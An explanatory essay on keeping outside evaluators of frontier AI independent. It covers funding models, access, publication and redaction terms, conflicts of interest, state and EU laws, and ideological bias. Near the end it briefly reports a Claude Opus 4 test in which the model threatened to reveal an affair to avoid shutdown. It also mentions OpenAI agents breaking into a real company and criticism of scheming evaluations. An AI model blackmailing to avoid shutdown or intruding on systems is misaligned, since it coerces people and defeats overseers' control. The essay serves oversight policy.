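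Refusing a developer's money removes an evaluator's most obvious interest, but the developer can still offer other benefits. In an earlier statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR said that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had given it some non-public access and computing credits for its research. An evaluator that charges nothing must also raise money elsewhere, usually from donors, who may have their own views on AI.

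If an evaluator charges a fee, the fee should at least not depend on the result. Charnock and colleagues take this condition from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Kalkar and colleagues apply it in both directions, so that an evaluator would earn no bonus for a favourable report and no extra money for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each failure it found would search hard, but would also have a reason to report trivial failures as serious ones.

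An evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes for repeat business. If half its income comes from one developer, losing that client could force it to close. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose paying evaluators through an intermediary. A law would compel developers to pay into a common fund in advance, and the fund administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, without seeing their findings. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. Companies listed in the US already pay compulsory fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors, as drug companies do to support the FDA's reviews of their products.

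Voluntary funds give weaker protection. Meta, which owns Facebook, put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot easily take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more when the trust runs down.

Even a compulsory fund would not make evaluators independent of the industry as a whole. If a handful of developers supplied all the money, every evaluator would have some interest in their continued success, and the developers could lobby together for lower fees. This pressure would be much weaker than the fear of losing a particular client. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, which would make it harder for developers to underfund it.

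### How much evaluators can see, and for how long

Even if a developer cannot influence an evaluator's opinion, it can still influence what evidence the evaluator sees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that they provide anything else the evaluators ask for unless they can give a specific reason to refuse.

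Kalkar and colleagues want an independent arbitrator to settle disputes over access. They also propose a useful rule that an evaluator that does not get what it needs should be able to report insufficient evidence as a proper result. Otherwise a developer could pass by withholding whatever would have made it fail. Under this rule, withholding information would hurt the developer, as it hurt the additive manufacturer when the regulator knew that a laboratory report existed.

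But an evaluator can only complain about records it knows or suspects are missing. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. Evaluators currently reach the first level at best, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, even an independent evaluator's clean report therefore depends partly on the developer's honesty.

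An assessment can also go out of date soon after it ends. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers, so a developer might release six models between annual audits. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to have a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. But evaluators who spend years in the same office may become friendly with the people they assess. One proposed remedy is to rotate staff, although each newcomer must then learn the company's systems. Another is to have colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings.

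### Who decides what the public reads

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

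Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been less generous in private negotiations. According to two unnamed people, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

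The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can use a right to redact to achieve much of what a right of approval would. Redwood Research explains that in the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the assessment's scope and terms. To protect readers, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on how to describe the redactions. Their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens by stating that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is reassuring if one trusts the investigators, but OpenAI could have refused to agree to it.

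On 15 October Anthropic announced more specific terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

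Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal the hidden information. These terms are much better than those of the August investigation, and close to what more than 200 researchers asked for in a public letter in September. Reuters does not describe a similar team at OpenAI.

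SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic can refuse to approve a review, the published reviews may be unrepresentatively favourable. Anthropic says it needs this control while new evaluators learn how its models work, and it may later expand SecureBio's rights. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a developer may block findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment, so that readers would know a report was missing.

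*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot choose or remove her, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

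### Shares, past jobs and future jobs

Individual evaluators can also have their own interests. AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues report that under AEF-1, people should withdraw from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Clubic reports that Anthropic likewise requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

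A more lenient rule would bar only the people who lead an assessment from holding shares, and let the rest of the team keep theirs if they disclosed them. This might help an evaluator hire former employees of a developer, who may have shares they cannot easily sell. But it would exempt junior staff, who often run the tests and decide which odd results to mention. Because a safety report could affect AI companies' share prices, a complete ban during the assessment seems worth the inconvenience.

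Past jobs are harder to deal with. An evaluator could refuse to employ anyone who has ever worked for or advised a frontier AI developer, but Charnock and colleagues call this impractical and undesirable because so few people have the relevant expertise. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and say it overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators that developers hire. People on FDA committees made the same argument about drug experts, and others disputed it. The argument is probably stronger for AI, because a university scientist can study a drug independently, but one who has never worked for a developer has few ways to learn how it monitors its agents.

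A ban would also ignore how long ago a job ended and whether the person hopes to return to it. Most proposals therefore concentrate on timing and disclosure:

- Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.
- Charnock and colleagues would also consider a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor of the company she assessed.
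- Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law forbids financial auditors to sell their clients certain other services.

The last rule may matter for Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a large consultancy that sells many services besides evaluation. The waiting periods may deter young researchers from evaluation work if it closes off the best-paid jobs in their field. The proposals come largely from people in or near the evaluation business, including several METR employees among Brundage's co-authors. They know the work well, but they would lose staff or clients if the rules were stricter.

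### What the law requires

Four legal instruments deal directly with outside evaluators. The table follows the descriptions in Kalkar and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues.

| Instrument | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test their models | 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law | Enacted July 2026, audits from 2028 |
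| California SB 813 | Organisations seeking official status as independent verifiers must satisfy a state agency of their expertise, independence and methods | Enacted September 2026, status needed by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | Enacted September 2026, registration by 2029 |

The EU code binds only the companies that sign it. SB 813 provides for approved evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Illinois comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. Its SB 315 also makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check the safeguards against them.

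As described here, none of the four stops a developer from choosing its own evaluator. In Illinois, the developer must "retain" the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of frontier AI companies. It is unclear how an auditor can be financially independent of a company that pays it every year. If regulators accept any auditor that owns no shares in the company, developers will still be able to shop for a lenient auditor, as issuers did with credit rating agencies. If regulators also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, the law will do more to prevent this.

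*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended another protection for third-party evaluators, a legal safe harbour that shields them from legal action over testing done in good faith. Without one, an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften what it writes.

The federal government had not imposed comparable duties by the autumn of 2026. The accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce.

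### Evaluators with strong views

Some critics worry instead that evaluators will exaggerate the danger. Many people who evaluate frontier models hold strong views about catastrophic risk. After the investigation at OpenAI, one of the three investigators who went there wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The writer stressed that this was a personal opinion, and it may simply reflect what the investigators found. But a reader who considers such fears overblown might wonder how the same person would treat ambiguous evidence.

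Kalkar and colleagues use the term "ideological capture" for the danger that one school of thought will come to control independent evaluation. They worry about what evaluators ignore as well as what they overstate. Drawing on work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, they argue that evaluators and developers' staff often know one another socially and think alike about the risks of AI. Both groups may study whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon but fail to check whether an employer's use of the same model to screen job applicants rejects qualified people.

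If this is right, an evaluator's alarm will not neatly offset a developer's wish for reassurance. The two may disagree about how large a catastrophic risk is, but both assume that catastrophic risk is what should be measured, and Longino argued that such shared assumptions escape criticism. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake, since two of the four run a project that tests AI in everyday use, and a broader definition of risk would make such work more important. Their argument also does not show that concern about catastrophe is mistaken. A field may concentrate on catastrophic risks because they are the most serious.

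The charge of exaggeration is better supported. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests of "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model secretly works against its users. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerate what the results meant. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called the method "effectively designed to grab headlines".

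In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers gave each model access to a fictional person's emails, which showed that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most news coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended making the demonstration as shocking as possible, saying that it educated people about the risks.

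A demonstration of this sort shows that a model can do something under arranged conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, which risk reviewers also need to know. The criticism is fair on that point, but it doesn't show that outside evaluators are the alarmists, because a developer ran the study and a government evaluator criticized it. The suspicion that models misbehave only in contrived tests has also become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

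Kalkar and colleagues concede that disclosure and recusal work better for money than for ideology. They accept that evaluators will have views, and ask only that they keep those views from determining the findings in advance. One safeguard is for evaluators to write down their planned tests before starting and report any later exploratory findings separately. This prevents an evaluator from trying twenty scenarios and presenting the most frightening one as the planned test.

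They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their staff on samples with known answers, sometimes without telling them which samples are tests. Suppose somebody mixes 50 harmless and 50 dangerous records of a model's behaviour into an evaluator's normal work. An evaluator who flags 48 of the dangerous records and 20 of the harmless ones is too easily alarmed, while one who flags 30 of the dangerous records and none of the harmless ones is too easily reassured. A regulator could compare the two without knowing who paid them or what they had published. The method works only for records whose correct classification is undisputed, so it could show whether an evaluator is too easily alarmed or reassured, but not how likely a catastrophe is.
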